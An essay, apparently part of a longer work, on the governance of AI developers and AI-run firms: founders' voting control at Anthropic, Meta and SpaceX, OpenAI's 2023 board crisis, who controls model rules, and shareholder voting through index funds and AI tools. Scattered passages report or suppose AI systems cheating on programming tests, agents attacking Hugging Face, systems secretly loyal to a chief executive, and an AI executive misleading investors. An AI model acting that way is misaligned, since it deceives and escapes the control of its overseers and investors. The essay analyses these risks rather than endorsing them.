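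Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore recommended sunset clauses, which end the extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), they examined the governing documents of American dual-class companies. At a substantial majority of these companies, the controller could keep control with less than 10 per cent of the equity, and at a sizable fraction, with less than 5 per cent.

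Share prices fit their argument fairly well. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compared dual-class companies with similar companies that had one vote per share. Investors paid more for the dual-class companies around the time of listing, but this premium faded as the companies aged. However, founders choose their own voting rules, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

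A ten-year sunset clause might also do little good at an AI company. If AI systems take over most work within five years, the founder will still have all her votes when the company makes its most important decisions.

### Who has the votes at the AI developers

Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta closely resembles that of the founder in the first example. According to company filings, he held a little over 13 per cent of the shares in 2025 and about 61 per cent of the votes. In 2019, a shareholder proposal to give every share one vote failed, even though, by one estimate, about 83 per cent of the votes from outside shareholders supported it.

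Such a founder bears only a small part of the cost when he is wrong. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It had spent years resisting activist shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. An owner with 13 per cent would bear about $2.3 billion of the full amount, and the other owners would bear the rest. Nobody can know whether listening to the activists would have avoided the payment.

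Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive jobs at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019. Together they still had just over half the votes in 2025, because they hold shares with ten votes each and a large class of Alphabet's shares has no votes. Neither has a majority alone, so each needs the other or outside shareholders to win a vote.

Elon Musk can control SpaceX without other shareholders' support. He controlled roughly 85 per cent of the votes before the company listed its shares in June 2026, and it is nearly impossible to fire him, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, so investors who bought shares for the rocket business also own part of an AI company. Investors knew about Musk's votes and still supplied $75 billion, a record at the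 time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 its commercial business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. OpenAI put the foundation's stake at about 26 per cent. Microsoft therefore owned slightly more than the foundation, but only the foundation could appoint and replace all the directors.

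The foundation's safety and security committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it can't make the company build something else. Shareholders have a similar power to block a merger. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so they were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that the company would be ready to list in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. OpenAI has not yet published what voting rights new shareholders would get.

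### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, after pricing its shares at $83. At that price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, describes five classes of shares.

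| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company set up by seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
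| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to elect the other three, so public investors can't decide any seat. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the company's warning that these investors can't change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

The founders' Class F share protects their control more than ten-vote shares would, because its power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Their holdings, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some options. That is roughly 13 per cent of the company, about the same as Zuckerberg's stake in Meta. But Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. If all seven founders gave away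 that much, they would own less than 3 per cent. Ten-vote shares would then no longer guarantee them a majority, but the Class F share would still give them 50.1 per cent of the votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that issuing more shares won't reduce their votes either.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it. This spreads power more widely than at SpaceX or Meta, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, needs the votes of at least three other founders. One of them could be his sister Daniela, the company's president.

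The trust is supposed to be the outside check. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic announced the appointment of one of them, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, as shareholders of an ordinary company would.

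At times the trust has also lacked the board majority it is entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The other three directors, including chief executive Amodei, could have tied any vote, and the company's rules would have let him break the tie in their favor. There is no sign that the board ever split this way.

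The company's charter at that time gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. After reading the new filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. The Class F share eventually expires, but he thinks this will happen long after the company expects AI to have transformed the world.

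Public shareholders won't gain much when it expires. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes the board slower to replace. The trust can keep electing most of the directors.

Supporters of this structure want the company to be able to turn down profitable but dangerous projects. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His shareholders can't vote him out whether he keeps this promise or breaks it. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

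Votes don't protect him from every kind of business pressure either. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale brought in more. Anthropic will have to find the rest of the money no matter who has the votes.

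### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power against the chief executive, and he was back within five days.

The nonprofit still fully controlled OpenAI at the time. The nonprofit's six directors answered to no shareholders, and Microsoft had no board seat despite having committed about $13 billion. On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed Sam Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them but gave no details. Brockman resigned the same day.

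Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Over the weekend the directors negotiated with him, then appointed a different interim chief executive. Early on Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

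Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt OpenAI's plan for a sale that would let them cash in shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no employees.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Altman did not rejoin it at first and agreed to an investigation. In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

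OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but it couldn't keep the company running without the employees who wanted him back. Microsoft and the other investors got the result they wanted without casting a vote. They needed the employees too, because their best threat was to hire or fund those who were ready to leave.

The directors also made mistakes that another board might avoid. They hardly explained their decision, even to their own staff, and seem to have had no plan for keeping employees or investors on their side. With better evidence and a respected successor ready, they might have succeeded, so this one case doesn't prove that boards can never remove a popular chief executive.

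The same dispute could go differently at a company run by AI. Seven hundred researchers can threaten to resign, but AI systems doing the same work can't join another employer unless somebody copies or releases them. The directors can dismiss the chief executive on Friday and have the company running normally on Monday if the systems obey the board, but the dismissal changes little if the systems are secretly loyal to him.

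### Who can change a model's instructions

Developers write documents that describe how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. They train the model on examples of that behaviour. People or other AI systems score its answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Someone who can edit the document, change the scoring or order retraining can change the model's goals, even without owning shares.

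OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules above instructions from businesses that build products with the model, and those businesses above ordinary users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also describes three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the businesses that use Claude, and users. When they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Neither document gives shareholders a place in the ranking.

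Shareholders can still try to influence a model by electing directors who will have its rules rewritten. A united majority could do this at a company with one vote per share, but it could take a year or more, and a developer might train several new models in that time. At Anthropic, public investors can't even elect such directors. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, buying shares largely doesn't change who decides Claude's rules.

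Shareholders also can't use proposals or charter amendments to force a company to add a rule that its AI systems obey the owners. Most shareholder proposals at American companies are requests that the board can ignore. Most changes to a Delaware company's charter need shareholder approval, but the board has to propose them first.

Aligned AI systems would serve shareholders in proportion to their shares only if somebody trained them that way. People who expect shareholders to inherit an AI-run economy tend to assume this will happen, but the executives and engineers in charge could choose differently. They might train the systems to obey the chief executive or a joint committee with the government, as in *AI 2027*. If AI improved very quickly, they could make the decisive choice between two annual meetings, and most shareholders would have no direct way to affect it.

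A chief executive would find it hard to make such a change in secret. The staff who train the models would have to help or fail to notice, and any of them could resign or tell the government. If he replaced them with loyal but less capable people, the new team might ruin the model. He would also have to stay ahead of every rival developer and risk prison, when he could instead enjoy being one of the richest people in the world. On this reasoning, future models seem more likely to keep following rules like today's, which require them to serve users, respect the law, and accept changes from an authorized board.

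The chief executive might gain control without a secret plot. Over several years, he could fill important jobs with people who trust him and influence who sits on the board that approves changes. Each step could look harmless. Anthropic tries to guard against this in its constitution, which instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic both writes the constitution and trains Claude, so it could remove that instruction from a later version.

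Even the people who write these documents don't fully control how AI models behave. Models still cheat on programming tests that their developers want them to solve honestly, and OpenAI never told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

Owning shares doesn't seem to give anyone a vote over a model's values, but shareholders may not need one to keep their income. An AI system that respected the law would pay a dividend because the company owed it, just as it would pay a supplier's bill, regardless of who the shareholders were or what they wanted. It would also accept new directors after a valid election. Shareholders would then have only as much control as the company's voting rules gave them. At Anthropic, a perfectly law-abiding system would take its orders from directors chosen by the trust and the founders.

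## Who casts shareholders' votes

At most listed American companies, no founder has enough extra votes to overrule the other shareholders, who could replace the board if they agreed. But most people who own shares through a pension or a fund never see a ballot. Professionals vote on their behalf, often on the advice of other professionals, and some of these professionals have begun to take advice from AI systems.

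### One vote on its way to the ballot

Suppose a nurse has $60,000 in a workplace pension, of which $300 is in a carmaker. Another shareholder has proposed that a person approve every contract above $10 million before the carmaker's AI purchasing system signs it. The nurse would support this, but she doesn't know about the proposal, or even that she has money in the company.

The trustees of her pension fund hire an index-fund manager to invest the money and leave the voting to the manager. Their job is to make sure the fund can pay its pensions, so they know a lot about how long members live but very little about carmakers.

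That manager charges a small percentage of the money it looks after to copy an index. Its stewardship team, the employees who handle voting, decides how to vote the carmaker's shares. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy explain in *Mirror Voting* (2026) that these teams are small and apply the same policies to tens of thousands of ballots. The team may have met privately with the carmaker's directors, but it has never asked the nurse what she wants.

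The team can buy help from a proxy adviser. The two largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, sell research, recommendations and software that submits votes. An analyst at the adviser reads the carmaker's proxy statement, the document a company sends out before a shareholder meeting. The adviser doesn't need to own any of the carmaker's shares, so it may lose customers if its advice is bad, but it won't lose money on the shares.

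Finally, an AI voting tool might compare the proposal with the manager's written policy. The manager pays for the tool's speed and consistency, but it has no information about the nurse. It recommends voting no, someone on the team accepts the recommendation, and her $300 counts against a proposal she would have supported.

Few votes involve all of these parties. Some managers do most of their own research, and managers who pick individual shares know more about each company than index fund managers do.

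### Which votes a board must obey

The carmaker's board could have ignored the proposal about contracts even if it had won. Shareholders of a typical Delaware company vote on several kinds of questions, and only some of the results bind the directors.

| Vote | Effect |
|---|---|
| Electing directors | Binding |
| Removing directors | Binding, but at a company with a staggered board shareholders usually need to show cause |
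| A merger, or a sale of nearly all the assets | Binding, but the board has to propose it |
| Changing the charter | Binding, but the board has to propose it |
| Changing the bylaws, the company's internal rules | Binding, and shareholders can propose it, but a bylaw can generally govern only how the board decides, not what |
| Executives' pay | Advisory |
| Most other shareholder proposals | Advisory |

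Advisory votes get some force from the binding ones, because directors who ignore a request that 70 per cent of shareholders supported give those shareholders a reason to vote against them next year. That threat is limited because, under Delaware's default rule, an unopposed director needs only one vote to win. Shareholders who want to replace her have to nominate a rival. Many large companies ask a director to resign if she gets less than half the votes, but the board usually decides whether to accept the resignation.

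Advisory proposals may also become rarer. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed scrapping the rule that governs when companies must include shareholders' proposals in their proxy materials. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents. The plan would also make it easier for companies to vote shareholders' shares on proposals missing from the proxy card. Shareholders would have to tick a box to prevent this, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026). A&O Shearman expects a court challenge if the SEC goes ahead (*Filling The Void*, 2026).

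### A quarter of the votes

The law professor John Coates warned in 2018 that a dozen or fewer people would soon control most public companies. He called this "the problem of twelve". A year later, Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that the three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, might cast about 40 per cent of the votes at large American companies within two decades.

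At that time the three cast about 25 per cent of the votes at companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020). In June 2026, Hu and colleagues wrote that index funds cast roughly a quarter of the votes at the largest companies. The newer figure covers index funds in general, not just these three managers, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest a rapid rise. Around a dozen people at the three firms vote on behalf of millions of savers.

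If the three managers cast 25 of every 100 votes and all vote the same way, their side wins as long as it gets more than a third of the other 75. They don't always agree, which limits their power.

In 2021, a small investment firm called Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve board seats at the oil company ExxonMobil, though it owned only about 0.02 per cent of the shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets* (2026) attributes the result to the index funds' votes, not to the proxy advisers. Engine No. 1 had to persuade only a handful of people, which is much easier than persuading millions.

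### Why an index fund has little reason to study one company

Bebchuk and Hirst's main complaint was that fees give index-fund managers little reason to research how to vote. Suppose a manager holds 8 per cent of a $50 billion company. The manager spends $300,000 studying the company, then casts a vote that raises the company's value by 1 per cent. The manager's clients gain $40 million, but if the manager charges 0.05 per cent a year, its own income rises by only $20,000 a year. Rival funds that track the same index also gain, without paying for any research.

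The managers reply that they have a strong reason to vote well because they can't sell. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, wrote to companies in 2018 that an index fund has to keep a company's shares as long as the company is in the index, which makes voting more important. Other defenders point to the managers' size. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the advantage large managers have in setting standards for the whole market, and on the incentive their large stakes give them.

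The arithmetic supports either side, depending on what the manager studies. Suppose it spends the same $300,000 on a question that affects every company, such as whether boards should have a committee to supervise AI, and its votes raise the value of a $2 trillion portfolio by 0.1 per cent. Its fees then rise by $1 million a year. So an index fund can afford to develop a good general policy on AI, but it can't easily afford to check whether one carmaker's AI system obeys the board.

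### Voting by default

Some investors automatically vote as a proxy adviser recommends, a practice known as robovoting. Their staff can change a vote, but if they do nothing, software submits the adviser's choice.

American regulators helped create this habit, as Daly (2026) admitted in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech he gave as head of the SEC's investment management division. In 1988 the Labor Department treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to the plan's members. Over the following decades, investment firms concluded that they had to vote every share. SEC letters, since withdrawn, suggested that firms could avoid conflicts of interest by handing votes to an adviser. Buying recommendations was cheaper than reading thousands of proxy statements, and it felt legally safe.

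Researchers disagree about how much power this gives the advisers. An adviser may recommend what its clients already want, in which case a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of influence. Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan tried to separate influence from agreement in 2010, using uncontested director elections. They estimated that an ISS recommendation moves 6 to 10 per cent of the votes, much less than popular accounts suggested. This is enough to decide a close vote but not to remove a popular director.

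Hu and colleagues also calculated that, of more than 600,000 ballot items between 2005 and 2025, thousands would have had a different result if index funds had copied the advisers. The index funds evidently weren't following the advisers that closely, so "robovoting" probably describes some smaller investors better than it describes BlackRock.

### The campaign against proxy advisers

Critics of the advisers in American politics mostly object to the firms' positions on climate change and diversity. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that names ISS and Glass Lewis. He told the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Labor Department to increase their oversight of the industry, according to Huber, Rosemergy and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Targeting Proxy Advisors*. The FTC was already investigating whether the two firms had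 broken competition law, as Bloomberg Government reported in *SEC to Examine Proxy Advisory Process, Chair Atkins Says* (2025).

The SEC sued ISS in 2026, and in November a court ordered the firm to hand over voting data and its clients' identities, according to Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026). In April, Representative Bryan Steil introduced a bill that would require proxy advisers to register and would restrict robovoting, according to a summary on congress.wiki (2026).

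States have also intervened. Texas passed a law in 2025 that required advisers to warn clients when their advice rested on anything other than financial returns. A federal judge stopped the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis just before the law took effect. A group of state attorneys general has announced an investigation into how BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street vote.

In October 2025, Glass Lewis announced that it would replace its single standard recommendation with four views, oriented towards management, governance, activism or sustainability, according to The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). It has since postponed the change by eight months, to September 2027. Companies whose financial year follows the calendar won't come under the new system until spring 2028, according to Meridian's *Glass Lewis Ending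 Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026). ISS has introduced research services without recommendations, according to Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch 'benchmark' or 'house' policies from 2027* (2025).

An investment firm that used to accept Glass Lewis's standard recommendation will have to pick a voting policy. The firm will then choose the default instead of Glass Lewis, but the nurse will still have no part in the choice.

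### Copying other shareholders, or asking the savers

On 2 December 2026 the SEC confirmed that an index-fund manager doesn't have to vote the fund's shares if its client agrees. Under the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, they can also agree that the manager will abstain, copy other shareholders' votes or ask the fund's investors how to vote, according to K&L Gates' *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026). The client has to give informed consent, but when the manager runs a mutual fund, the client is the fund itself, so the fund's board can agree to any of these arrangements without consulting savers.

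In mirror voting, funds split their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If index funds own 20 per cent of a company and three quarters of the other votes favour a merger, the funds cast 15 per cent for and 5 per cent against. Hu and colleagues found that mirror voting would have changed only 12 results in two decades, while abstaining would have changed about 2,000. Abstaining could also have left meetings without a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. Their June draft estimated that one meeting in ten would have lacked a quorum, but the SEC cites a September version that estimates about 3 per cent.

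A count of only 12 results suggests that the index funds' own judgement rarely decides a vote, at least once the ballots go out. However, most ballot items are routine, and the 12 tended to be contentious. The count also leaves out any plan that a company dropped because BlackRock objected in a private meeting.

Mirror voting gives extra weight to the shareholders who vote. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Mirroring the Market* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with 100 shares, half of them held by an index fund. Only one of the other shareholders votes, in favour, so the fund casts all 50 of its votes in favour and the proposal passes. Turnout at real meetings is far higher. But if AI-run investment funds became large shareholders, mirroring would multiply their votes too. If index funds held 25 of every 100 shares, AI-run funds would need only 38 of the other 75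 for a majority.

Pass-through voting instead lets the fund's investors decide. BlackRock began offering it to some institutions in 2022, and Vanguard and State Street opened programmes for individuals in 2023. According to Hu and colleagues, clients with about a quarter of the eligible institutional money at BlackRock have signed up, but fewer than 5 per cent of the individual accounts it invited have done so. Cooley's *Glass Lewis to Replace Benchmark Guidelines With Tailored Proxy Voting Policies* (2025) reports that individual participation at Vanguard more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, though from a small base.

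In most of these programmes, savers pick a voting policy from a menu rather than vote on individual proposals. Proxy advisers designed many of the policies. Brav and colleagues, who studied Vanguard's programme, worry that it could move power from well-informed fund managers to advisers with poor incentives. They calculated that if savers in all Vanguard's index funds had voted as the participants did, sixteen close votes in 2024 and 2025 would have gone the other way. In 2024, two proposals against management would have failed, because participants liked policies that support management. In 2025, activists whom Vanguard had opposed would have benefited.

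ExxonMobil lets its individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares with the board. This saves them from considering each vote, but it gives more votes to the board, which shareholder votes are supposed to keep in check.

### Do AI tools take the vote away?

JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisers for American companies in January 2026, according to an internal memo reported in Reuters' *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). It instead uses an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to Banking Dive. *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, "Proxy IQ"* (2026) adds that the tool gives recommendations to portfolio managers and helps manage the votes.

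JPMorgan's portfolio managers therefore still make the final decision, and the firm can rewrite the tool's instructions at any time. In that sense it has more control than a robovoting firm that lets an outside adviser set the policy. But a person at the adviser has usually looked at the proposal, while nobody may have looked at it when an AI tool is used.

The tool's power depends on how often managers overrule it. In a speech published in full in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, Daly observed that overriding any default takes effort. Suppose the tool makes 30,000 recommendations a year and managers change 300. They may have read all 30,000 and agreed with 99 per cent, or read only the 300 they changed. A firm could find out by asking managers to decide a random sample of votes before they see the recommendations. If they disagree with the tool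 on far more than 1 per cent of the sample, the tool is effectively casting many of the firm's votes.

Like AI auditors, voting tools built on the same language model may all make the same mistakes. Companies could also learn to write proxy statements that the model rates favorably. An AI-run company might be very good at this, since it could test thousands of drafts on a similar model before publishing one. Some investors would also use a developer's model to decide how to vote on that developer's directors.

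### Do they give the vote back to small owners?

The hopeful case is that AI could help people with votes they don't have time to study. A fund of 500 companies with ten ballot items each produces 5,000 votes a year. At five minutes per vote, the nurse would need more than ten working weeks. Daly imagined an AI agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements, compares them with an investor's stated values and recommends votes almost for free. He was speaking mainly to investment firms and wanted people to review the results, but a saver could use such an agent too.

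*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes that funds use language models to predict how each investor would vote. The fund gives the model information about investor *i*, such as her stated preferences, and asks for the probability that she would support proposal *k*. Her weight is her share of the fund:

v<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> / (total of all investors' money),

where s<sub>i</sub> is the amount she has put in. The fund multiplies each probability by the investor's weight and adds up the results.

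Small design choices can change how a fund votes. Suppose three investors own 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a fund, and the model estimates their probabilities of supporting a proposal at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The weighted total is 0.36 + 0.14 + 0.10, or 60 per cent in favour. If the fund first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, only the first investor counts as a yes, and support drops to 40 per cent. A fund that votes all its shares with the majority would vote for the proposal under the first method and against it under the second, so whoever picks the method has some of the investors' power.

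The proposal sensibly calls for collecting investors' real votes and testing how well the model predicts them. Other evidence gives some reason for caution. *LLM Voting* (2024) compared GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 with people choosing public projects to fund. The models' choices varied less than people's and were affected by the order of the options. Newer models may do better, and company ballots are a different task.

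Better predictions wouldn't give the nurse any legal power, because the index fund has the right to vote the carmaker's shares. However carefully her AI agent studies the proposal, it can't vote unless her pension fund and the index-fund manager pass the vote through to her. The low enrolment so far suggests that most savers wouldn't respond even then, so somebody would have to choose a default for them.

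If a model guessed her vote and she never looked at it, she would have about as much control as she has now, although the guess might suit her better than BlackRock's policy. She would have a real say if she could tell the agent that she wants a person to approve large contracts, and her $300 then counted in favour of that. Her say would still be very small, and her vote at the carmaker would still be advisory.

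## Whether selling shares or refusing money still disciplines a company

A shareholder whose vote changes nothing can still sell her shares or refuse to invest more. Selling affects the company only through its share price. Refusing to invest more can leave the company unable to pay its bills, but only if it needs outside money.

### How a falling share price hurts a company

Selling shares takes no money out of the company, even when many shareholders sell at once. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index full of technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, but none of that came out of their bank accounts.

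A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise new capital. Suppose a company with 100 million shares needs to raise $1 billion. At $50 a share, it has to issue 20 million new shares, which leaves its existing shareholders with 83 per cent of the business. At $25 a share, it has to issue 40 million, which leaves them with 71 per cent.

A low share price can also attract a takeover. The law professor Henry Manne argued in 1965 that a company's share price tends to reflect how well its managers run it, so an outsider can profit by buying a badly run company and improving it. Suppose the shares would be worth $50 under good managers but sell for $30 under the present ones. A bidder could offer $40, replace the managers and make up to $10 a share. Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* describes this as rival managers competing to run the company. Managers who fear such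 a bid have a reason to keep the price up even if nobody makes one.

*Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the empirical research, concludes that the threat of hostile takeovers has no meaningful benefit as a check on bad managers. Boards have also had strong defences against takeovers since the 1980s. The best known is the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount, making the bid far more expensive.

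A large shareholder who sells will typically push the price down, which hurts managers whose pay depends on it (Dasgupta 2020). Edmans (2009), in *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia*, showed how such a shareholder could influence a company without being able to intervene in it. A shareholder with a 5 per cent stake has good reason to investigate and might discover that managers have cut research to improve this year's profit. If she sells, the price falls even though reported earnings look excellent. Managers who expect this have less reason to sacrifice the company's future for short-term profit.

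The threat of selling shares doesn't always work so simply. *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009) shows in a model that the threat often reduces agency costs, but that giving the large shareholder more private information doesn't necessarily strengthen the threat. Many large shareholders are also fund managers, and *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows* (Dasgupta and Piacentino) shows that the threat becomes less credible when these managers compete for clients' money. One likely reason is that selling a big stake looks like admitting a mistake.

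### Why an AI-run company could ignore its share price

A company that pays for its growth out of profits doesn't issue new shares, so a low share price costs it nothing. It could even buy back its own shares cheaply.

Takeovers fail when insiders hold most of the votes. A bidder could buy every Meta share that Mark Zuckerberg doesn't own and still lose every vote to him. Size also protects a company, because hardly anyone could raise enough money to buy one worth a trillion dollars. A bidder would also need some assurance that the company's AI systems would obey the directors she appointed.

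An AI chief executive has no salary or shares to lose. Its developers could train it to raise the share price, which might motivate it more reliably than any bonus motivates a human, but it might learn to raise the price by misleading investors. Human founders and directors would still own shares, so as long as they make the important decisions, a falling price will hurt the people in charge.

Companies also use shares to pay their staff. OpenAI spent $2.6 billion on share-based pay in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. If its shares lost half their value, it would have to give staff twice as many to pay them the same amount. A company that replaced its staff with AI systems would no longer have this problem.

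Even where all these pressures work, they punish low profits rather than disobedience. The newsletter business that keeps running gambling advertisements against its owners' wishes may be worth more because of them, in which case a bidder would gain nothing by removing them. If a company stopped paying its owners and investors expected this to be permanent, its share price would collapse, but no sensible bidder would buy it even then unless the new owners could make it pay them.

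### Refusing new money

Investors have much more power over a company that spends more than it earns. If it has $2 billion in the bank and loses $500 million a month, it has four months to find more money, cut its spending or close. Investors can make demands before they pay, even if they have no votes.

In 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, but it could put in much less if OpenAI didn't change its legal structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change that October. It also had its own reasons to restructure, and its nonprofit kept control, so SoftBank's money only partly explains the change.

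OpenAI had a harder time with investors in 2026. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to $15–20 billion as investors grew more worried about the cost of AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The first $11 billion arrived by 6 November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Interfax-Ukraine later put the total at $15 billion. These figures come mostly from unnamed sources, and The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from OpenAI about the round.

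The lower valuation barely hurt OpenAI's existing owners. At $1.25 trillion, $15 billion buys 1.2 per cent of the company, compared with about 1.1 per cent at $1.4 trillion. The smaller amount of money matters more. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding shares given to staff. At that rate, $15 billion would cover about four months of losses. Operating losses also exclude most spending on new equipment. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030.

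OpenAI was in no immediate danger, since it had raised $122 billion in March and the November valuation was 47 per cent higher than the March one. But investors who thought the company was spending too much could still limit the money available to it, which is more than most shareholders achieve by selling.

Refusing to invest in a company disciplines it only if other investors refuse too. If one investor turns OpenAI down because she dislikes its safety record, the company has many others to ask. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined its November round, and banks had raised about $3 billion for it from individuals in March.

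Investors also lose the power to discipline a company by refusing it money once it can fund itself. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half between the second and third quarters, although its losses also grew. Other technology companies are already profitable. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) says that large technology companies' cash flows and investments in shares have paid for most AI infrastructure so far.

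But borrowing is rising fast. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the large companies building AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. World Journal puts what they owe at more than $4 trillion, including commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets. So companies that could ignore new shareholders may still depend on lenders. But lenders mainly want their money back with interest, and they have little reason to object to a company draining a river unless the lawsuits might bankrupt it.

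Shareholders who want lasting control have to get it in writing while the company still needs their money. SpaceX's investors supplied $75 billion in June 2026 without a written guarantee of lasting control.

### How much of the investing is automatic

Machines already do much of the trading in shares. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, account for about half of American share trading by common estimates. Hedge funds that rely on algorithms did about 27 per cent of investors' share trading in 2017, according to a figure quoted in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023). The two groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Index funds, which follow a simpler rule, held more money than actively managed funds in the United States for the first time at the end of 2023, according to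 the research firm Morningstar.

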